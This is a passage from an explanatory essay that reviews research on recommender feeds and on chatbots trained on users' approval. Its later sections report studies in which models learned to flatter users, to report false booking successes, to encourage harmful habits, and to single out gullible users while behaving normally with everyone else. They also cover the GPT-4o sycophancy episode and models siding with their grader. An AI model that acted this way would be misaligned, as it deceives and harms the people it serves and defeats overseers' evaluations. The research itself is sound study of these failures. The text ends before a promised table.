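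Suggestions reduced the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans. The two reductions were statistically similar, but Indians relied more on the suggestions, which supplied 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans' text. Indians also gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

The researchers also report that Indians edited suggestions in a larger share of their tasks, 63.5% against 59.4%. They tested this difference by resampling the data 100 times and treating each resample as a separate observation, which exaggerates the certainty. Given the random variation they report, chance alone would be expected to produce a larger gap, so this is weak evidence that the suggestions suited Indians less well.

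Evidence that writing styles converged is stronger. The average similarity score between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unassisted style more than the reverse, though both effects were small. A program that classified essays as Indian or American was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. For the emails, which had no festivals or dishes as clues, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of essays by the same 118 people as independent, so their very small p-values deserve little weight, but the different measures all suggest convergence.

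One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with suggestions, left out such details and described family gatherings, new clothes and a time filled with happiness and warmth, which could apply to a festival almost anywhere.

There is much less evidence that anyone's preferences changed. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared as a favourite in three Indian essays with suggestions and none without. But the first festival suggested was always Christmas, and Indians chose it about as often with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). They chose an Indian public figure less often with suggestions (16 of 36) than without (13 of 24). Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small for a strong conclusion. Even if the suggestions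 did lead more people to name sushi, those people may have accepted a convenient answer without coming to like it.

People who got suggestions had them for all four tasks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept writing the same way after the suggestions stopped. GPT-4o also didn't learn from these writers beyond using the text it was given. If a company retrained a model on the sentences people accepted, it would add the feedback loop that made simulated users more alike in Chaney and colleagues' work.

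Suggestions can affect people's opinions as well as their wording. In the main experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, writing with a model whose suggestions favoured a particular view moved people's own stated views towards it, though such a shift may not last. This benefits whoever wants the view to spread, and the writer may not know that the suggestions are slanted.

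### Learning to influence a partner

The machine in the bar task learned to influence people by experimenting on them. A system can also learn this from recordings of people who weren't trying to influence each other. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) demonstrated this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it experiment.

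For their first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games in which both people played normally and five in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. They then changed the scoring so that soups counted double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered them, and counted double in another if they contained only tomatoes. They tested the trained agent with ten new people in 30 games per kitchen.

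In the first kitchen, the agent learned to leave a plate near its partner and fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped her onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The researchers checked that this manoeuvre didn't occur in the recordings, but some players had put plates on counters and others had picked up nearby plates. The algorithm estimates a situation's value from what followed it, so it can learn from one recording that a plate near the partner leads to deliveries, and from another how to put a plate there.

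In the second experiment, tomato soups counted double, and the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from her recent moves. It learned to block her way to the onions until she seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then return to its own work. This agent scored higher with people than the alternatives. When the researchers replaced the human partner with a program that always picked onions, all the agents did about equally well, so the advantage came from changing what people did.

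Hong and colleagues also point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is less convincing evidence of influence, because collecting ingredients and cooking the first soup takes time, and people get better with practice.

The partners changed their actions and, in the second experiment, apparently their strategy for the rest of the game. The researchers didn't test whether they kept the new strategy in later games with someone else. Both players benefited if the partner cared about the score the researchers had chosen, but if she had her own reasons for making onion soup, the agent only hindered her. The paper warns that the same methods could do harm if the objective is wrong, and gives recommender systems as an example.

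The experiment weakens one argument that feeds would not learn to steer people, because a system would have to find a long sequence of unpopular recommendations by chance. A company's records might already contain the parts of such a sequence, from different users at different times, and offline training could join them together. But joining them is much easier in a kitchen with six possible moves and a partner who reacts within seconds than in a news feed whose effects on a reader may take months to appear.

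## Evidence from real recommendation feeds

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that click-maximising feeds were already changing their users. He wrote that "the solution" to maximising clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like to click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

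In the 2021 post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Groff didn't doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences. But matching people's current tastes seemed likely to bring far more clicks, so Groff asked for evidence that any system was changing preferences yet.

None of the replies settled the matter, but some clarified it. One commenter offered the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so the feed shows them more of it, and this makes them more extreme. A feed could radicalise people this way without gaining anything from it. Another commenter thought that algorithms are under strong pressure towards the behaviour Russell described if preferences are malleable and the algorithms are strong enough to detect this, and that both conditions probably hold. Ozzie Gooen pointed to stories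 of people who had become more extreme after watching partisan news, and argued that a feed which directs people to such sources will change them too.

Groff replied that news channels probably change people through long exposure, so a feed would have to recommend many videos to have the same effect. The clicks on those videos would surely matter more to its reward than any later change in the viewer. This is a good reason to doubt that feeds give up many clicks to change people, though changing people doesn't always require giving up clicks.

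### Three claims that need different evidence

Russell's argument combines three claims:

1. Feeds change what people think or want.
2. The change makes people easier to serve.
3. Training selected the system because it makes that change.

Researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them afterwards to test whether the feeds changed them. To find out whether the change makes people easier to serve, researchers would also have to put everyone back on the same feed and see whose clicks are easier to predict, or who clicks more. Groff proposed a similar experiment.

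Surveys can't show why training produced a particular system. That would require knowing whether training would have picked the same system if its recommendations had been just as appealing in the moment but hadn't changed anyone. A commenter on Groff's post guessed that it would, because extreme political content gets clicks in the short term anyway. The same commenter suggested making an algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click and a less clickable item that polarises the people who click it. A feed that only matches current tastes would not favour the polarising item. The simulated recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans made much the same choice in favour of polarising content. The commenter wasn't sure that suitable content existed for a real test.

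### Taking the ranking away

The largest experiments on whether feeds change people took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns both. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half.

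After three months, the researchers found no significant difference in political knowledge, how far apart people were on the issues, or *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the other party). Iyer also describes an experiment that removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and one that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably affected polarisation.

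These results are good evidence that changing a feed for a few months doesn't transform people's politics. They are weaker evidence that years of using a ranked feed had no effect, because everyone in the chronological group had used one before the experiment. That group also still saw posts shared by friends who had ranked feeds. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study, so the comparison group didn't have the usual feed either.

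Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* adds that short-term changes in a product generally don't affect survey measures of stable attitudes. It also objects to using the chronological feed as a baseline, because the feed's effects depend on which posts are eligible to appear. A chronological feed of only friends' own posts would probably perform very differently from one that included posts from pages and groups.

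### Changing what the ranking favours

Experiments can also keep a recommender but change what it recommends. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

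In the first three, each person saw an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For half the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the rest saw an even split. People watched for 23 minutes on average. The researchers measured their views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

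The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12, but they had almost no effect on opinions. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

The surveys in all three experiments could reliably detect small effects, of between 0.02 and 0.04. Moderates' opinions responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people. But an extra like-minded recommendation in each set of four made little difference to how much the videos persuaded them.

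The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the increasingly extreme sequence again had no substantial effect on attitudes. The researchers had to construct these sequences because the real recommendations they collected didn't become more extreme. Extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

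Liu and colleagues note that their results don't rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a few susceptible people. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, so earlier versions may have had effects that the version they sampled didn't.

The clearest evidence that ranking can change feelings comes from an experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which looked for posts expressing several kinds of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for a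 week. Control groups kept their original feeds.

The researchers asked people to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People shown fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those shown more hostile posts gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

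Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than the experiment can show, because people took the final survey the day after the experiment ended. Some effects had gone by then. Hostile posts made people sadder and angrier when they answered questions inside the feed, but not when they looked back on the week.

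### Switching the algorithm on

Most experiments start with people who already use a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could also test the effect of switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one, because X let users choose between the two in 2023. They surveyed active American users, paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them again. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the ranked one.

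The table gives the effect of switching in each direction, compared with staying put, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
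| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the results in the "switched on" column except the last row are statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column are. For example, 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

If switching the ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the combined score would have fallen by about 0.12. The group that switched it off was three times as large, and its result was precise enough to rule out a fall of that size.

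Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and political activists and demoted news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later went back to the chronological feed. The researchers checked what each person's chronological feed would contain after the experiment and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts among people who had switched the ranking on. Participants in the Meta experiments may likewise have kept following accounts that the ranking had introduced them to, in which case removing the ranking would have come too late to undo that effect.

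The explanation is plausible, but it depends on small numbers. The researchers could see which accounts were followed by 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Among them, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't, a difference of about ten people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, may also have reacted differently from other users for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

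Even so, this is the best evidence that a commercial ranking system, working as its owner designed it, changed people's opinions. It doesn't follow that the system gained anything from the change.

Opinions also aren't quite the same as preferences. Someone who becomes more worried about immigration after reading about it may want the same things as before but believe something new. Groff made this distinction, though Gooen thought the line was thin, citing disagreement about abortion. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor et al., 2022), a field experiment on a film recommendation site, found that recommendations increased viewing more than just bringing films to people's attention did, and that part of the effect came from information. Someone who learns from a recommendation that she would probably enjoy a film can decide to watch it without any change in her tastes.

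### Outrage and impulse

A feed can also get more engagement by finding content that people respond to even though it conflicts with their values. In the Stanford-led study *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this on X. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 American users and asked them how important each value on a standard list of 19 was to them. The list includes tradition, caring and security. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in each post.

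The researchers compared people's ranking of the values with the order in which posts expressed them and the order in which X promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean that two orders were the same, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. People's own rankings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the Republican figure was slightly positive.

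People's own likes and reposts generally agreed with their values. Their replies agreed less, and for Democrats the average correlation was −0.07. A feed can treat a reply as a sign of interest even when the person is arguing with the post. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so even rare arguments could have strongly influenced the ranking.

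Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says the algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest". That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the summary goes too far when it says that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since their likes and reposts indicate the opposite. It also says that the feed drifts further from people's values as it gets better at reading their behaviour, but the study didn't measure this.

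Epstein and colleagues are more careful, and say that the proposed mechanism still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is particularly thin. They analysed 961 engagements from 149 people, and 6.8% were replies, which would be only about 65.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since given this explanation some support. The 404 Media article *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post in which Bier wrote that the component predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. X had recently given that component a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, and Bier wrote that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, though he gave no data. If he was right, much of the problem came from how the feed scored immediate responses, and the company could reduce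 it without undoing any changes the feed had made in its users.

The model of impulsive and reflective selves by Kleinberg and colleagues explains how engagement can rise while a person's preferences stay the same. As before, p is the probability that the impulsive self takes the next item, and q the probability that the reflective self still wants more. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it still wants more, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items in a session is

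1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where the first term counts items up to the point at which the reflective self has had enough, and the second counts those after it. The expected net value of the session to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so that each item she wants is worth 1 more to her than doing something else, and each item she doesn't want is worth 1 less. The company can change its content in two ways that lengthen her sessions by the same amount.

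| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.50 | 0.86 | 8 | 6 |

Either change makes her sessions a third longer, but one halves what she gets from a session and the other raises it by half. Only the content differs between the rows, and she has the same two selves in each.

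The model describes scrolling, but angry replies may work in a similar way. Our reader could reply every evening to an insulting post about the school budget while wishing the feed would stop showing her such posts. She would reply more often even if her political views and her taste in articles stayed the same.

Surveys of real users suggest that something like this happens. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten newest from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets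 less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

People can enjoy what they choose on impulse. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants and enjoyed them more, but they felt that they had spent their time less well and were less inclined to use the service again. A company that measured only the first session would favour these recommendations, even though they made people less likely to return.

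### Whether changed users are easier to serve

None of the experiments above measured how predictable people were before and after using a feed, so they did not test the central part of Russell's claim. The results that come closest to testing it are ambiguous.

In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the ranked feed used X more, but the researchers measured their use while they were still on that feed. They may have used X more because the posts were more engaging, because seven weeks of those posts had changed them, or both. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, so the difference in content could easily explain the increase.

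Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party but found no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reposted posts. If hostility made people much more valuable to the feed, the group that saw more hostile posts should have used X more. The differences in liking and reposting were in that direction, but too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers think any real effect would be small, though it might grow over more than a week.

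Liu and colleagues' slanted recommendations kept moderates who started with a liberal video watching for 7.3 minutes longer, but made those who started with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes sooner. The researchers suspect that the "moderates" in their samples leaned liberal. If so, the extra time would have come from matching tastes people already had, as one would expect from Groff's argument.

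*Ensuring Ethical AI* describes a longer-term study of Amazon that used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. Among more than 50,000 users, the barrier rose significantly over time. But the measure can be calculated only for some users, so the result may not apply to Amazon's customers in general. The barrier could also rise because the recommender responds more slowly to new interests, even if customers' preferences are no more fixed than before.

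A better test would start with Groff's design. Researchers would randomly give people either a ranked feed or a neutral one for several months, then move everyone to the same feed with items that neither group had seen. They would train a new model for each group on the same amount of data and compare the models' errors in predicting clicks. Using the company's existing model would be unfair because it would have learned more about the people on the ranked feed. The researchers would also have to track people who quit, since a feed can seem to have made its users more predictable when it has only lost the unpredictable ones.

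### What platforms have disclosed

Even if such a test found that feeds make people easier to serve, it wouldn't show that training had favoured a feed for that reason. For that to happen, training would have to reward the feed for the later effects of its recommendations, and companies have published only limited information about whether it does.

One reply to Groff's post linked to a paper in which Facebook described deciding when to send notifications using deep reinforcement learning, with a method that can take later rewards into account. The commenter took this as a reason for more concern, but noted that it was unclear from the paper whether a myopic method, which ignores later rewards, would have worked as well. Any incentive for the system to change people would also depend on whether the information it used about them reflected their preferences.

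YouTube's published work is the best-known example of reinforcement learning applied to recommendations themselves. A company's use of reinforcement learning doesn't establish that its feed steers people, because the system might only plan over a single evening, or might recommend the same videos as one that considers only the immediate response. Pinterest has described rewarding later engagement, but according to Boutilier and colleagues, most important recommenders still optimised for the short term in 2023.

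A/B tests can also credit an algorithm for its later effects, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms use these tests to find the algorithms that best retain users. In a workshop their paper describes, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using people's survey answers in ranking can improve retention, so selecting for retention can favour giving people more of what they say they want rather than steering them.

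None of these disclosures compares a real feed with one trained on users it couldn't change. That comparison would decide between Russell's explanation and the simpler one. A company could approximate it by training two versions of its ranking model, only one of which is rewarded for later clicks, and checking whether that version accepts fewer immediate clicks in order to show items that change people. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to randomise what people see, but they can't retrain the feed.

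## Chatbots that learn from users' approval

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial feed, but they can retrain some chatbots, because companies such as Meta let anyone download certain language models. They can therefore test whether rewarding a model for users' approval teaches it to win approval in ways nobody intended. Other studies have looked at the people using chatbots. What a model learns and how its users change are separate questions, since a model can learn to exploit a user's weaknesses without changing her.

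### From a thumbs-up to a reward

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict text, which its developer then fine-tunes into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning used in fine-tuning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal might measure whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it.

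Developers have often estimated what people like by paying annotators to choose between two replies, then training a *preference model* to predict those choices. A user's thumbs-up tells them less, because she rates one reply without seeing an alternative. But it costs the company nothing and comes from an actual customer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that user feedback could make the service more personal. They used a training method that needs only some replies marked good and some marked bad, so it can learn directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

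Suppose our reader asks a chatbot to check her letter to the council about the school budget, and then gives its reply a thumbs-up. The chatbot could have earned this in several ways:

- It found a wrong figure in the letter.
- It told her that the letter was superb.
- It said that her figures matched the published budget, although it had failed to open the document.
- It talked her into dropping the figures and sending a short, angry letter, which is easier to write well.

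The company records the same thumbs-up each time. The first three replies fit what she already wanted, a good letter and some reassurance, though the flattery and the false check may leave her with mistaken beliefs. The last reply gets its thumbs-up by changing what she wants to send.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and others played the users. Training then repeated three steps:

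1. The current model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as liked and the worst-rated sixteenth as disliked.
3. Training made replies like the liked ones more likely and replies like the disliked ones less likely.

They did this in four settings, with simulated users who could be won over by a bad reply.

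| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels tempted by a harmful habit | Support for the habit | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Report a false success, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Action advice | Can't decide whether to do something harmful | A good experience after doing it | Leave out the risks |
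| Political questions | Asks a question that hints at a political view | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved appropriately, with the exception of some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained model replied that one missed dose probably wouldn't matter much. The patient stopped taking the drug and came back to say how good it felt.

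An ordinary feed seemed unlikely to find a long campaign of persuasion by chance. These models could learn extreme replies much more easily, because training could reach them in small, rewarded steps. Each reply can be slightly more encouraging than the last and earn a slightly better rating. The models also didn't need to be trained to maximise long-term reward. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. Because flattery earns a good rating immediately, training a chatbot to maximise only immediate reward offers little protection against it.

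Only the action-advice setting clearly rewarded the model for changing what users did. In the others, the model mostly exploited what was already true of users, who wanted encouragement or couldn't see that a booking had failed. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in a user's preferences or values.

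### Singling out susceptible users

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a drinking problem don't want it to recommend drinking, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only some of these users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The model also saw notes about each user, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

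Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies and behave normally with everyone else. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, differing only in the character traits in the notes. In both, he is a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

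A little arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l. If the model had to treat everyone alike, the harmful reply would pay only if

0.02g > 0.98l,

so the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If the model can tell the groups apart, it loses nothing with the other 98%, and any gain at all makes the harmful reply worthwhile for the 2%. The size of the group still affects how often training comes across such users, but it no longer affects whether exploiting them pays.

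In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the tests varied how easy those users were to identify. When the only clue was whether a user's notes said they liked red or blue, the model learned to use it, and did so faster than when the notes called users gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" prompted extra caution at first. When both groups opened with identical messages and notes, the model had to identify the gameable users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, because it misidentified many of the others, in 20% of conversations with them.

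In the conference version of the paper, Williams and colleagues say more cautiously that training *can* produce this kind of targeting, depending partly on how easily the model can recognise susceptible people. Months of conversation stored by a real memory feature might contain plenty of clues that a user is gullible, even though the feature wouldn't label anyone that way. Paid annotators are usually harder to exploit individually, because the model has no information about the person who will rate its reply and can learn only what works on most annotators.

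### Safeguards and realism

The researchers tried two main safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and instead discouraged people from booking. When a ticket search for a film festival failed, for example, it suggested to a user worried about subtitles that a whole weekend of them might be tiring.

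In a talk about *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll said that every safeguard they tried had failed. The paper's description, "partially effective", fits the results better. Carroll's worry that the process could turn into a game of whack-a-mole is reasonable, though, because filtering removes only the methods that the filter recognises and leaves the reward for approval in place.

Standard tests missed much of the damage. One benchmark measures how far a user's stated opinion shifts the accuracy of a model's answers. The original model scored 0.14 and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored 0.13. A model trained with extra safety data still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting, even though it had a better score of 0.06. A general test contains few of the cues that set off the targeted behaviour, so a company would have to test the model on conversations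 like those used in its training.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and harmful actions always lead to better ratings later. They think the simulated feedback is plausible for at least a small minority of people, and say that only experiments with real users could show how often such behaviour arises. They didn't run any, because repeatedly deploying these models would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

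Since the researchers told the simulated users to reward harmful replies, it isn't surprising that those replies received higher ratings, and the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do the same. But it is good evidence that safety training can fail within a few rounds, and that a model can confine its bad behaviour to the people who reward it. A company that looked only at average ratings would see them improve despite the harmful replies.

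### The GPT-4o update

A similar but milder problem appeared in a commercial chatbot a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

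The behaviour is called *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

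An invented example shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9, and approval has weight w in the total. The rewards are then

0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.9 − 0.3w for the candid reply, and

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w for the flattering one.

The candid reply wins as long as w is below about 0.57, so raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't change the winner, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 does. Several small changes could therefore each look harmless alone but reverse the result when combined.

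Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. However, the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured users' approval. If rewarding approval had pushed the model towards flattery, asking more users whether they approved was unlikely to reveal the problem. The test could even increase the flattery, since choosing the version people like best selects for approval again.

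Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let users choose between default personalities and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. As with feeds, that last change could help or harm users, because a focus on long-term satisfaction penalises advice that a user comes to regret but also rewards influence that makes her easier to satisfy.

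This is the clearest public case of a provider linking users' ratings to a change in a chatbot's behaviour, but it is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal. It reported only a change in the model, and neither account includes measurements of whether a few days of flattery altered anyone's opinions, decisions or later ratings.

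### Feedback and memory since then

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback remains central to fine-tuning, although developers now often combine it with artificial examples generated from a written specification or constitution for the model. This gives developers a source of reward other than approval, but they must still decide what happens when the two conflict.

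Reinforcement learning can affect whether a model sides with its grader or with its users or developers when they want different things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The grader and the user were separate in that experiment, but when users' ratings supply the reward, the user is also the grader. The conflict is then between the reply she will approve of now and the one that would serve her better.

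Memory gives a chatbot more information about its user. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Some researchers want models to adapt to individuals much more than they do now. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a single reward for everyone serves an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everybody. Experts and beginners also need different explanations of the same thing.

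These are real benefits, and most of them involve learning about the user without changing her. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of psychological manipulation and proposes "bounded" personalisation, in which models adapt to individuals within safety limits that apply to all. But a model can keep to such limits with nearly everyone and break them with a few. Williams and colleagues expect separate models for each user to make feedback gaming worse, because each could specialise in one person's weaknesses. A provider that adopted Gârbacea's proposal would have to check that the limits held for the people most likely to reward a breach, because averages across all users wouldn't show this.

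### What flattering advice does to people

The best causal evidence that sycophantic chatbots change people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions.

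The Reddit figure somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people. The researchers selected only posts with a verdict against the author, so the community's approval rate was zero by design, and any second judge would disagree with some of the verdicts. Cheng and colleagues obtained similar results when they used paid online workers' judgements instead. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer the newest.

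Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight exchanges with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. The researchers assigned the replies and chatbots at random, so differences between the groups show what the replies caused.

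The table gives the effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

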